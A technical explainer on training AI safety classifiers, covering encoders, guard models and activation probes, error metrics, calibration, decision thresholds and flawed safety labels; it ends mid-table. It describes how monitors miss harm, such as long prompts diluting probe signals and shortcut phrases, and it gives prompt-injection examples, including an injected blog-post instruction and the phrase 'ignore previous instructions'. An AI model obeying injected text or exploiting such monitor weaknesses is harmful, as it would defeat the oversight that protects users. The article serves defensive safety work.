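# Binary cross-entropy training of safety classifiers, and its limits for rare harms

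## What does a safety classifier do, and how are its errors counted?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm, so that an AI system can block the text or check it further. Companies that run large language models add these classifiers because they cannot count on the main model to refuse every harmful request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give this as the reason Google DeepMind monitors its Gemini models with separate classifiers. Most safety classifiers learn from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit those labels, and the usual measure of fit is a loss called binary cross-entropy.

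### One exchange and the points where a classifier may score it

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to read a supplier's email and draft a reply. Developers call an assistant that uses tools an agent. The model receives the worker's prompt and issues a tool call, here a request to open the mailbox. The mail program returns the text of the email, which is the tool output. The model then reads the email together with the prompt and writes its response.

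Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which its cloud service can run a classifier: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two middle points exist only for agents. When a classifier flags text, the service can block it or, if the model is not an agent, only attach a note to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a tool output looks like an attempt to hijack the company's coding agent, the system passes the text on with a warning. A second classifier in the same product approves or blocks risky actions before the agent carries them out.

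Checking only the prompt misses harm that enters later. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, several paragraphs in, turns into instructions for making a poison. Harm can also enter through tool outputs, which add text that the user never wrote and may never see.

A positive is an item whose correct label is "harmful", and what counts as one depends on the kind of text being classified. A prompt classifier labels the user's request. Its positives are requests for harmful help and, in many systems, jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. A harmful-output classifier labels the response, usually with the prompt as context, and its positives are responses with harmful content. A refusal is therefore benign even if the request was harmful. Lenin and colleagues count a response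 as unsafe if it opens by declining but then gives the procedure anyway.

A prompt-injection classifier checks material from third parties, such as web pages, emails and documents. Its positives are texts containing instructions aimed at the model, and those instructions need not look dangerous in themselves. In Microsoft's example, a document contains a line telling the assistant to announce on the company blog that its security has been breached. The line counts as an attack because it appears in third-party material, and it would be a legitimate request if an employee with authority over the blog had typed it. Microsoft's matching negative is an email that apologises for a late reply and passes on a link.

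A prompt classifier and an output classifier can give opposite verdicts on the same exchange and both be right, because a model may respond safely to a harmful prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and had another model label the 41,944 resulting pairs of prompt and response. About 53% of the prompts carried a "malicious" label, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the two labels agreed on barely half of the pairs. Part of the gap arose because two of the source datasets used "malicious" to mean an injection attempt rather than a request for harm, but most of the disagreements were prompts labelled malicious that got a safe response.

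Developers draw these distinctions differently, so two classifiers with similar names may have learned quite different tasks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a pair of small classifiers, puts injections and jailbreaks under the single label "malicious". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a jailbreak category for prompts but not for responses, because the team judges responses only by the harm their content could do.

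### Three designs

The smallest design in wide use is an encoder with a classification head. An encoder is a language model that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A pooling step combines these vectors into a single vector *v* for the whole text, and the head, one layer of adjustable weights, turns *v* into two numbers, one per label. The head in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) computes softmax(*Wv* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned weights and softmax converts the two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the harmful label is the score. Meta's two Prompt Guard models have 86 million and 22 million parameters, which is small for a language model. In Meta's sample code, "Hello, world!" gets a score of 0.001, and an instruction to ignore previous instructions gets 1.000. The models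 take in at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each.

A guard model is a full language model fine-tuned to answer whether a text is safe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents one with 12 billion parameters, Llama Guard 4. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of the answer. The conversation contains only the prompt if the model is judging a prompt, or both the prompt and the response if it is judging a response. Because the categories are ordinary text, a developer can rewrite them without retraining, although the model may not apply an unfamiliar category well. The model also provides a graded score, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Microsoft's *Llama Guard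 3 8B*, a catalogue page for an earlier version, uses the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe". A variant divides the probability of one answer by the sum of the probabilities of both, which excludes the probability assigned to other words. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses that ratio, computed for "safe", as a reward in training another model.

The third design, the probe, needs no second language model at all. As the monitored model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. For a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ at some layer, the simplest version averages over the tokens:

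*z* = *b* + (*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

Here *w* is a learned vector of weights and *b* is a learned constant. The logit *z* is the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of about −1.4 gives a score of 0.2.

Probes are popular because they use activations that the monitored model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), reports that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Simple averaging works poorly on long texts because the surrounding text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an averaging probe missed 99% of the cyberattack requests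 hidden in very long prompts, while a probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%.

Some systems combine these designs. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger fine-tuned model. HaloGuard 2.0 combines them within a single model, a small language model with a classification head that scores each token of the response.

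### Counting the errors

Whatever the design, the output is a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. The threshold turns a graded opinion into a decision, and decisions can be counted. Take an invented stream of 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful, and a classifier with these results:

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
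|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are truly harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it doesn't flag, 10 of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of *benign* items that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of *flagged* items that are truly harmful, 90 of 189, or about 48%.

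The last two are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals. A false-positive rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless items are flagged, not that 1% of alarms are false; in the table, more than half of the alarms are false. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so neither changes when harmful items become more or less common, provided the kinds of items stay the same. Precision is calculated from both columns, so it depends on how common harmful items are.

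Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%, while the one in the table scores 98.9%. Many papers instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.62 for the classifier in the table and zero for one that catches nothing.

A published error rate also depends on which items were tested and who labelled them. The false-positive rate varies with the choice of benign items. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier of cyberattack requests and measured a false-positive rate of 0.3% on everyday prompts. The rate was 14% on hard negatives, which are benign items that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The "true" labels also depend on the labeller's judgement. When two people labelled the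 same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and most other adjustments involve the same trade-off. It can be large, as in the classifier Anthropic uses to check its coding agent's actions. A fast first stage, tuned for caution, blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage to recheck flagged actions cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, so one more miss would raise the miss rate by about two percentage points.

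### Measures that need no threshold

Since every threshold gives a different pair of error rates, researchers often compare classifiers across all thresholds. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

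AUROC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, although nine tenths of the curve's width covers rates above 10%, where hardly anyone could run a classifier on live traffic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, therefore uses a logarithmic axis for the false-positive rate and measures the area only between 0.1% and 10%, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

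The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Benign items that outrank harmful ones lower it directly, which is why Mishra and colleagues preferred it for data with few harmful pairs. A classifier that scores at random has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence of harmful items, not 0.5, so you need to know the prevalence to interpret an AUPRC. In Mishra and colleagues' test set, 3.56% of the pairs were harmful. A version of Llama Guard 3 that they trained on prompts with responses reached an AUPRC of 0.885. When they withheld the responses, its AUPRC fell to 0.052, barely better than chance.

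Both areas measure only how well the classifier ranks items. Halving every score would leave them unchanged but ruin the classifier's calibration. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often items are actually harmful, so that one in five items scored 0.2 is harmful.

### Why harm is rare in ordinary traffic

Most people use AI systems for ordinary tasks, and few have the aims that the gravest misuse requires. Harms that involve no malice can also be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". Harmful responses are usually rarer than harmful requests, because models with safety training refuse much of what they should. The Qwen Team found that such models wrote unsafe responses so rarely that it used base models, which have not had that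 training, to produce examples. A prompt injection can occur only if someone has planted text where an agent will read it. A classifier may also cover only one kind of harm, such as chemical and biological weapons, which accounts for a small fraction of the already small share of harmful traffic.

The prevalence of harmful queries is hard to measure exactly because nobody labels all traffic. The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries in December 2025, or one in 2,000, but that rate includes false alarms and leaves out misses. When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues worked out running costs, they assumed that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. This assumption is reasonable for a general chatbot but would be a poor one for an agent under deliberate attack.

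Developers train and test classifiers on data that look very different from average traffic. Half of the roughly 70,000 training prompts in the representation re-use study were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons, and 30% of the responses in HaloGuard 2.0's main training corpus are unsafe. Test sets often overrepresent difficult cases. OpenAI built the mental-health tests in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

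## What does binary cross-entropy teach a classifier?

Binary cross-entropy measures how little probability a classifier gave to the correct label. Write *y* for the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and *p* for the score. The loss on one example is

*L* = −[ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because *y* is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms always vanishes. The loss is −ln *p* on a harmful example and −ln(1 − *p*) on a benign one. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible.

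### Where the formula comes from

A score can be read as a forecast that gives probability *p* to the label "harmful" and 1 − *p* to the label "benign". The probability given to the actual label *y* is *p*^(*y*) × (1 − *p*)^(1 − *y*), which equals *p* when the label is 1 (harmful) and 1 − *p* when it is 0 (benign). If the examples are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of these terms, called the likelihood. Choosing the weights that maximize the likelihood is one of the oldest ways to fit a model. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of the losses above, so maximizing the likelihood minimizes that sum. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces this way of scoring forecasts back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

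A benign item scored 0.01 has a loss of −ln 0.99, or 0.01, and one scored 0.3 has a loss of 0.36. A harmful item scored 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one scored 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. That last item accounts for about nine tenths of the four items' total loss. The loss also has no upper limit, since each further tenfold cut in a harmful item's score adds another 2.3.

### What one training step does

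Training proceeds by gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Every weight acts on the loss through the logit *z*, so the slope of the loss with respect to *z* tells us how hard each example pushes. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is (*p* − *y*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), and the slope of the score with respect to the logit is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying them cancels the awkward factor:

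d*L*/d*z* = *p* − *y*

The gradient is the score minus the label. Training lowers the logit when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. The table shows what would happen to the four items if one step could change each logit separately, by the size of its gradient.

| Label | Score before | Score minus label | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.0099 |
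| Benign | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.24 |
| Harmful | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.909 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.026 |

The first item's score hardly changes because it is already almost right. The missed harmful item gets the strongest push, but its score rises only to 0.026, so training needs many steps. The cancellation of *p*(1 − *p*) matters most for this item. If the loss were the squared difference between score and label, that factor would remain and the push would be about 0.02 instead of 0.99, so a confidently wrong classifier would learn very slowly.

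In a real classifier the logits can't move separately, because all the examples share the same weights. For the simple averaging probe, the gradient with respect to the weight vector *w* is (*p* − *y*) times the text's average activation vector. A step therefore adds some of each harmful text's activations to *w* and subtracts some of each benign text's, in proportion to the error on that text. Any other text whose activations are similar to those of the missed harmful item will also score higher afterwards. This is how a classifier learns to recognise harmful texts it never saw in training, and also how it comes to flag benign texts that resemble harmful ones.

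### Why the best score is a frequency

Suppose the training data contain 100 exchanges that the classifier can't tell apart, and 30 of them are labeled "harmful". The classifier has to give all 100 the same score *q*. Its average loss on them is −(0.3 ln *q* + 0.7 ln(1 − *q*)), which is lowest at *q* = 0.3 because the gradients cancel there. Each of the 30 harmful exchanges pushes the logit up with a gradient of 0.7, and each of the 70 benign ones pushes it down with a gradient of 0.3. Both sides total 21, so the score stays at 0.3.

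The average loss is 0.611 at a score of 0.3, 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.765 at 0.1. No score brings it to zero, because the remaining loss reflects real uncertainty about which exchanges are harmful.

Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better result than by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected result. Binary cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper. Some natural-looking alternatives are not, such as a loss equal to 1 minus the probability given to the correct label. Its average over the 100 exchanges would be 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 0. The classifier would therefore do best by scoring every exchange as certainly benign, although 30 of them are harmful.

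Error counts are also a poor guide to probabilities. With a cut-off at 0.5, every score below 0.5 produces the same 30 mistakes. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) makes the general point that error counting requires only the right decision, whereas log loss (another name for cross-entropy) requires the full probability. Suppose two equally large groups of exchanges are 0.1% and 10% harmful. A classifier that merged them would have to score both at about 5%. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would make no more errors than one that scored each group correctly, but its average loss would be about 0.033 higher. Training with cross-entropy therefore rewards a classifier for separating the groups, which is often the distinction that matters for rare harms.

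### What the guarantee requires

If every item's score equals the true probability that it is harmful, the classifier is calibrated, but a calibrated classifier's scores don't have to equal those probabilities. For example, a classifier that gave every item the prevalence (the overall fraction of items that are harmful) as its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling items apart.

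Training with binary cross-entropy is guaranteed to yield the true probabilities only under ideal conditions, one of which is enough data. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, point out that the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the number of examples grows without limit. If 0.1% of indistinguishable exchanges are harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the score that best fits the sample is 0.

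A large network trained on a small dataset may also learn to separate the 30 harmful exchanges from the 70 benign ones by some accidental detail, such as an unusual spelling. It can then push the training loss almost to zero by scoring each exchange near 0 or 1, although the detail predicts nothing about new exchanges. In Olmin and Lindsten's picture of training, the model first approaches the true probabilities and then drifts away from them, so stopping early helps by ending training near the point where the model is closest to them.

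The classifier must also be flexible enough to express the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single input number *x*. Positives and negatives are equally common, with negatives spread evenly between −3 and 1 and positives between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can't reproduce these steps because its logit is a straight-line function of *x*. Even with unlimited data, the curve that minimises cross-entropy climbs from about 0.2 to about 0.8 across the middle range, where the true value is 0.5.

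Błasiok and colleagues also explain when an imperfect model can still be calibrated. Suppose that 40% of the items scored 0.2 are in fact harmful. Replacing each 0.2 with 0.4 would lower the expected loss, for the same reason that 0.3 was the best score for the 100 exchanges. A classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement would lower the expected loss. A deep network can make such replacements with a few extra layers, so training has probably already made the easy improvements. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation, not a proof, of why many modern networks are well calibrated. It does not extend to logistic regression, and a linear probe is logistic regression on activations. But because a linear probe has an adjustable constant *b*, its mean score on the training set equals the share of harmful examples in that set when training has converged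 without any added penalty on *b*.

Finally, the texts the classifier scores in use must resemble its training data, because it learns the probability of harm in the training mixture. If half the training texts are harmful, a text that scores 0.5 is equally typical of harmful and benign texts. In a stream where one text in 1,000 is harmful, the same text has a 0.1% probability of being harmful. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the formula for this correction, which assumes that the proportions have changed but that harmful and benign texts each look as they did in training.

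A change in the texts themselves is harder to correct, because a classifier can lower the loss by using any feature that predicts the labels. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) makes this argument against guard models that predict a verdict word. When such models received a request about credit cards one token at a time, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, which also depended on the phrase's position. A classifier that relies on a shortcut like this can give good probabilities on the training distribution and poor ones elsewhere.

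A low loss on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do well on unfamiliar data. In a study of representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a large model as a classifier. It did as well as some fully trained models on a test set containing kinds of jailbreak absent from training, even though its validation loss was much higher than theirs. The researchers suspect that the larger underlying model generalised better, which the validation loss did not reflect.

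Guard models have been poorly calibrated when tested. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The lowest average gap of any model was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses. Several models put most of their verdicts above 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, one guard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration gap of 34.9 points, so a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the test sets differed from their training data, so we can't tell from these results which of the conditions failed.

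Developers can partly correct this after training, usually by fitting a simple adjustment to the scores on held-out labelled data, again by minimising cross-entropy. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by one constant, which makes an overconfident classifier's probabilities less extreme without changing how it ranks the items. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling useful mainly for classifying responses. The third condition still applies, because the adjustment needs labelled data that resemble the traffic the classifier will score.

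### The same loss in three designs

An encoder's classification head may produce two numbers, *a* for harmful and *c* for benign, and convert them to probabilities with softmax. The harmful probability is then e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*c*), which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *c*))). This is the sigmoid of the logit *a* − *c*, so training minimises the same loss whether the head produces two numbers or one. Developers can also attach several heads to one encoder. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes LeanGuard, an encoder with three linear heads, one for each part of its verdict. Each head has its own cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the encoder's weights as well as the heads' weights.

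For a probe, training leaves the monitored model alone and adjusts only the small classifier. Kramár and colleagues write the objective for Google DeepMind's Gemini probes as

minimise over *f* and *b*:  Σᵢ BCE( σ( *f*(*X*ᵢ) + *b* ), *y*ᵢ )

Here *X*ᵢ holds the activations for every token of prompt *i*, *f* is the probe, *b* is a constant, σ is the sigmoid function, *y*ᵢ is the label and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The team trained for 1,000 steps, each computed from the whole training set, and saw little or no overfitting on validation data. The objective does not include a threshold, so the team chose one afterwards.

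A guard model answers in words, but its training loss can still be binary cross-entropy. A language model's usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Mishra and colleagues applied this loss only to the tokens of the verdict, so the guards did not also learn to predict the text of the conversation. If "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens and the model gives no probability to any other token, the probability of "safe" is 1 minus the probability of "unsafe", so the next-token loss is exactly binary cross-entropy.

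If the two words carry only a share *m* of the probability, the loss splits into two parts:

next-token loss = −ln *m* + binary cross-entropy of the rescaled score

The rescaled score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by *m*. The first part of the loss penalises the model for giving probability to any other word, and it soon becomes small, adding only 0.01 at *m* = 0.99. The second part teaches the model to tell harmful from benign. Liu and colleagues rescale their scores this way, as does *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which also keeps the original probabilities as a check. When a label spans several tokens, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies their probabilities before rescaling.

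The rescaling can hide a serious mistake, because it produces a plausible score even when *m* is close to zero. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a guard that writes two line breaks before its verdict. The guard appeared to block nothing when they read the probabilities at the first position, where neither word was likely, but it blocked almost everything when they read them at the correct position. They now report the share of probability on the two words for every run.

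The equivalence is also limited when a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because training may include a loss on every reasoning token, which makes the binary loss one term among many. Some other classifiers are trained with the binary loss at each token of a response.

### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated score of 0.01 says that one such item in 100 is harmful. Whether to flag the item depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each counted as the extra cost compared with the right decision on the same item. Flagging an item with score *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, because the item is benign with probability 1 − *p*. Letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when

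*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An item scored 0.01 is well above it. If one false alarm counts as a loss of 1, flagging the item has an expected loss of 0.99, and letting it through has an expected loss of 10. Elkan similarly argues that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

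Binary cross-entropy doesn't account for how much damage is done by missing a harmful item or flagging a benign one. It treats the labels symmetrically, so a harmful item scored 0.01 and a benign item scored 0.99 have the same loss, 4.61. The loss depends only on how far the score is from the label, so a missed request for help with a nerve agent has the same loss as a missed insult with the same score.

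Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that the loss in effect averages over all possible costs. Let *c* be the share *A* / (*A* + *M*), which is also the best threshold. A harmful item scored *p* is missed at every threshold above *p*, and each of those misses has a cost of 1 − *c* if we scale the two costs to add up to 1. Weighting each *c* by 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)) and summing gives

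∫ from *p* to 1 of (1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c* = −ln *p*

which is the cross-entropy loss. The weights spread attention evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 therefore counts as much as a ratio of 1 to 1, and also as much as a ratio of 1 to 1,000, which few developers of safety classifiers would consider. Accuracy, by contrast, amounts to assuming that both errors cost the same.

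If training ignores how bad each kind of error is, two companies can use the same classifier with different thresholds, and neither has to retrain it when its priorities change. Elkan recommends learning probabilities from the data as they are, and only then accounting for how bad each error is. Kramár and colleagues likewise chose their threshold after training, by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. They gave the most weight to false positives on benign text unrelated to cyberattacks. This is compatible with misses being far worse than false alarms, because the weights apply to rates and benign items vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the false-positive rate should still get about ten times the weight of the miss rate.

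Handling the costs of errors through the threshold alone works fully only if the model can express the true probabilities. In *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove that with such a model and unlimited data, costs affect only the threshold. Their example of a model that is too simple uses a straight line to separate two overlapping clouds of points that a curve would separate better. Changing the threshold only slides the line sideways, but the line with the lowest cost also turns as the cost ratio changes, and the best lines for the two extreme ratios are at right angles to each other. A linear probe could have the same problem at a threshold of 0.1%, because cross-entropy fitted its direction without regard to that threshold. When the model is too simple, Dmochowski and colleagues recommend weighting the loss by the costs.

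## What does the loss assume about labels, and do safety labels meet the assumption?

Gradient descent will fit a classifier to any list of zeros and ones, so a low loss only shows that the scores match the labels. Anyone who reads the scores as probabilities of harm takes more for granted:

- each text has one correct yes-or-no answer;
- the label describes the same text that the classifier scores;
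- all harmful items count alike;
- whoever wrote the labels applied the policy that the classifier will enforce.

Widely used safety datasets fall short on every point, though by very different amounts.

### Labels that describe a different text

Prompt labels are the easiest to reuse, because they exist before any model has answered, but they are poor stand-ins for response labels. In the corpus of 41,944 prompt-response pairs from Mishra and colleagues, the two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, mostly by chance. With 53% of prompts labelled "malicious" and 3.66% of responses harmful, unrelated labels would agree on 0.53 × 0.0366 + 0.47 × 0.9634, or about 47% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible. Here it is (0.505 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472), or 0.06.

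At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, but a classifier trained on the prompt labels would learn to score exchanges with those prompts near 1. Better prompt labels could not fix this, because the outcome depends on which model answers. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. For the other 491, any single label would be wrong for some of the models.

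Of the 3,178 "malicious" labels, 2,658 came from two collections of prompt injections and 520 from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Most of the labels therefore marked injection attempts rather than requests for harm, so the agreement figure is a poor measure of how often models comply with harmful requests.

Human annotators can also judge the wrong text. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that many datasets contain a prompt and a response but only one label. Annotators who should judge only the response may judge the whole exchange, even when the instructions are explicit. Annotators can also leave out categories of harm. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which human and model majorities disagreed,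 and found that annotators had often picked one category when several applied, for example filing a conversation under financial harm and leaving out non-violent crime. If a classifier has a separate output for each category, its label for non-violent crime is then 0 when it should be 1.

### Texts without one correct answer

BeaverTails is a public dataset of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, with about 3.3 labels per pair. Annotators checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it was harmless in all of them. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time. If every pair had one correct label and annotators made errors independently at the same rate, each would be wrong about 10% of the time.

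Oesterling and colleagues describe two reasons for disagreement besides slips. The policy may be unclear. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote some. Or annotators may understand the policy but hold different views about what is harmful. A majority vote treats all of these disagreements as slips. More careful annotation helps with slips, and a clearer policy helps with ambiguity, but neither removes a difference in values.

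*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows how much labels can change when people relabel difficult prompts. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a large dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. The team trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts, ran them on the rest, and kept those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Without seeing the original labels, six university students wrote down what the user seemed to want and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the team later reduced to safe or harmful. The final set has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

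The new label differed from the old one for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% of all prompts changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among prompts written to disguise their purpose, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. The team deliberately chose prompts that the classifiers found hard, so these figures are not error rates for WildGuardMix as a whole. The new labels are also open to dispute, since the students' agreement with one another reached a kappa of only 0.55. Still, the new labels seem somewhat better for training, as substituting them for the old ones on the same prompts raised the F1 score on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811.

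The relabelling also shows that a score near 0.5 can come from a classifier's failure to learn or from disagreement between people. If these prompts had been true toss-ups, a fresh label would have matched the old one only a little more than half the time. It matched 72.5% of the time, so the original labels contained information that the three classifiers had failed to learn. The rest of the uncertainty was this disagreement, which no classifier could remove.

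When annotators disagree in this way, binary cross-entropy still has a well-defined best score, but its meaning changes. If one annotator in five would call a certain kind of text harmful and each text gets one label, the best score is 0.2. That is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would object, not the probability that the text is harmful. If each label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, the best score falls to 0.10, and with seven annotators it falls to 0.03. A classifier with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore flag the text if it was trained on labels from one or three annotators, but not from seven, even though the same share of annotators would object in each case.

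### Safer is not the same as safe

In some datasets, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, instead of judging whether each is harmful. Developers use these choices to train models towards preferred behaviour. The chosen response shouldn't automatically be labelled benign and the rejected one harmful, because both may be harmful, or neither.

The usual loss for comparisons is −ln σ(*s*(chosen) − *s*(rejected)), where *s* is a model's score for how good a response is and σ is the sigmoid function. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so the loss lacks the information that binary cross-entropy needs about where "safe" begins.

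Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the problem in two popular datasets by having GPT-4o-mini judge every response. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of the two responses, but the judge found 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. The team kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 6,962 of 43,452. In the part of HH-RLHF that they used, the preferred response was often just the more helpful one, and 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. For example, when a prompt asked for a senator's home address, the annotator preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal.

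Kumar and colleagues were training chat models, but the figures show how the same misreading would affect a classifier. With PKU-SafeRLHF, about four in five of its "benign" examples would be harmful, so it would learn to miss harm. With HH-RLHF, most of its "harmful" examples would be safe, many of them refusals, so it would learn to raise false alarms. The error comes from how the data is reused, not from the annotation, since PKU-SafeRLHF also has the separate safety label for each response that a classifier needs. Comparisons are also noisier than judgments of single responses, and in BeaverTails, annotators agreed on which response was less harmful only 60.91% of the time.

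### One label for mild and grave harm

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades responses from 0 (benign) to 4 (extreme risk), with separate rules for each of 11 topics. A model asked how to build a bomb might refuse (level 0), discuss the history and the law (1), outline the process in general terms (2), give detailed steps (3), or give steps with links to suppliers and encouragement (4). Binary labels put levels 1 to 4 in one class, so the loss treats them alike.

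The team tested several guard models on 988 responses whose levels human experts had checked. The table shows the percentage of responses at each level that each of three models flagged.

| Guard model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
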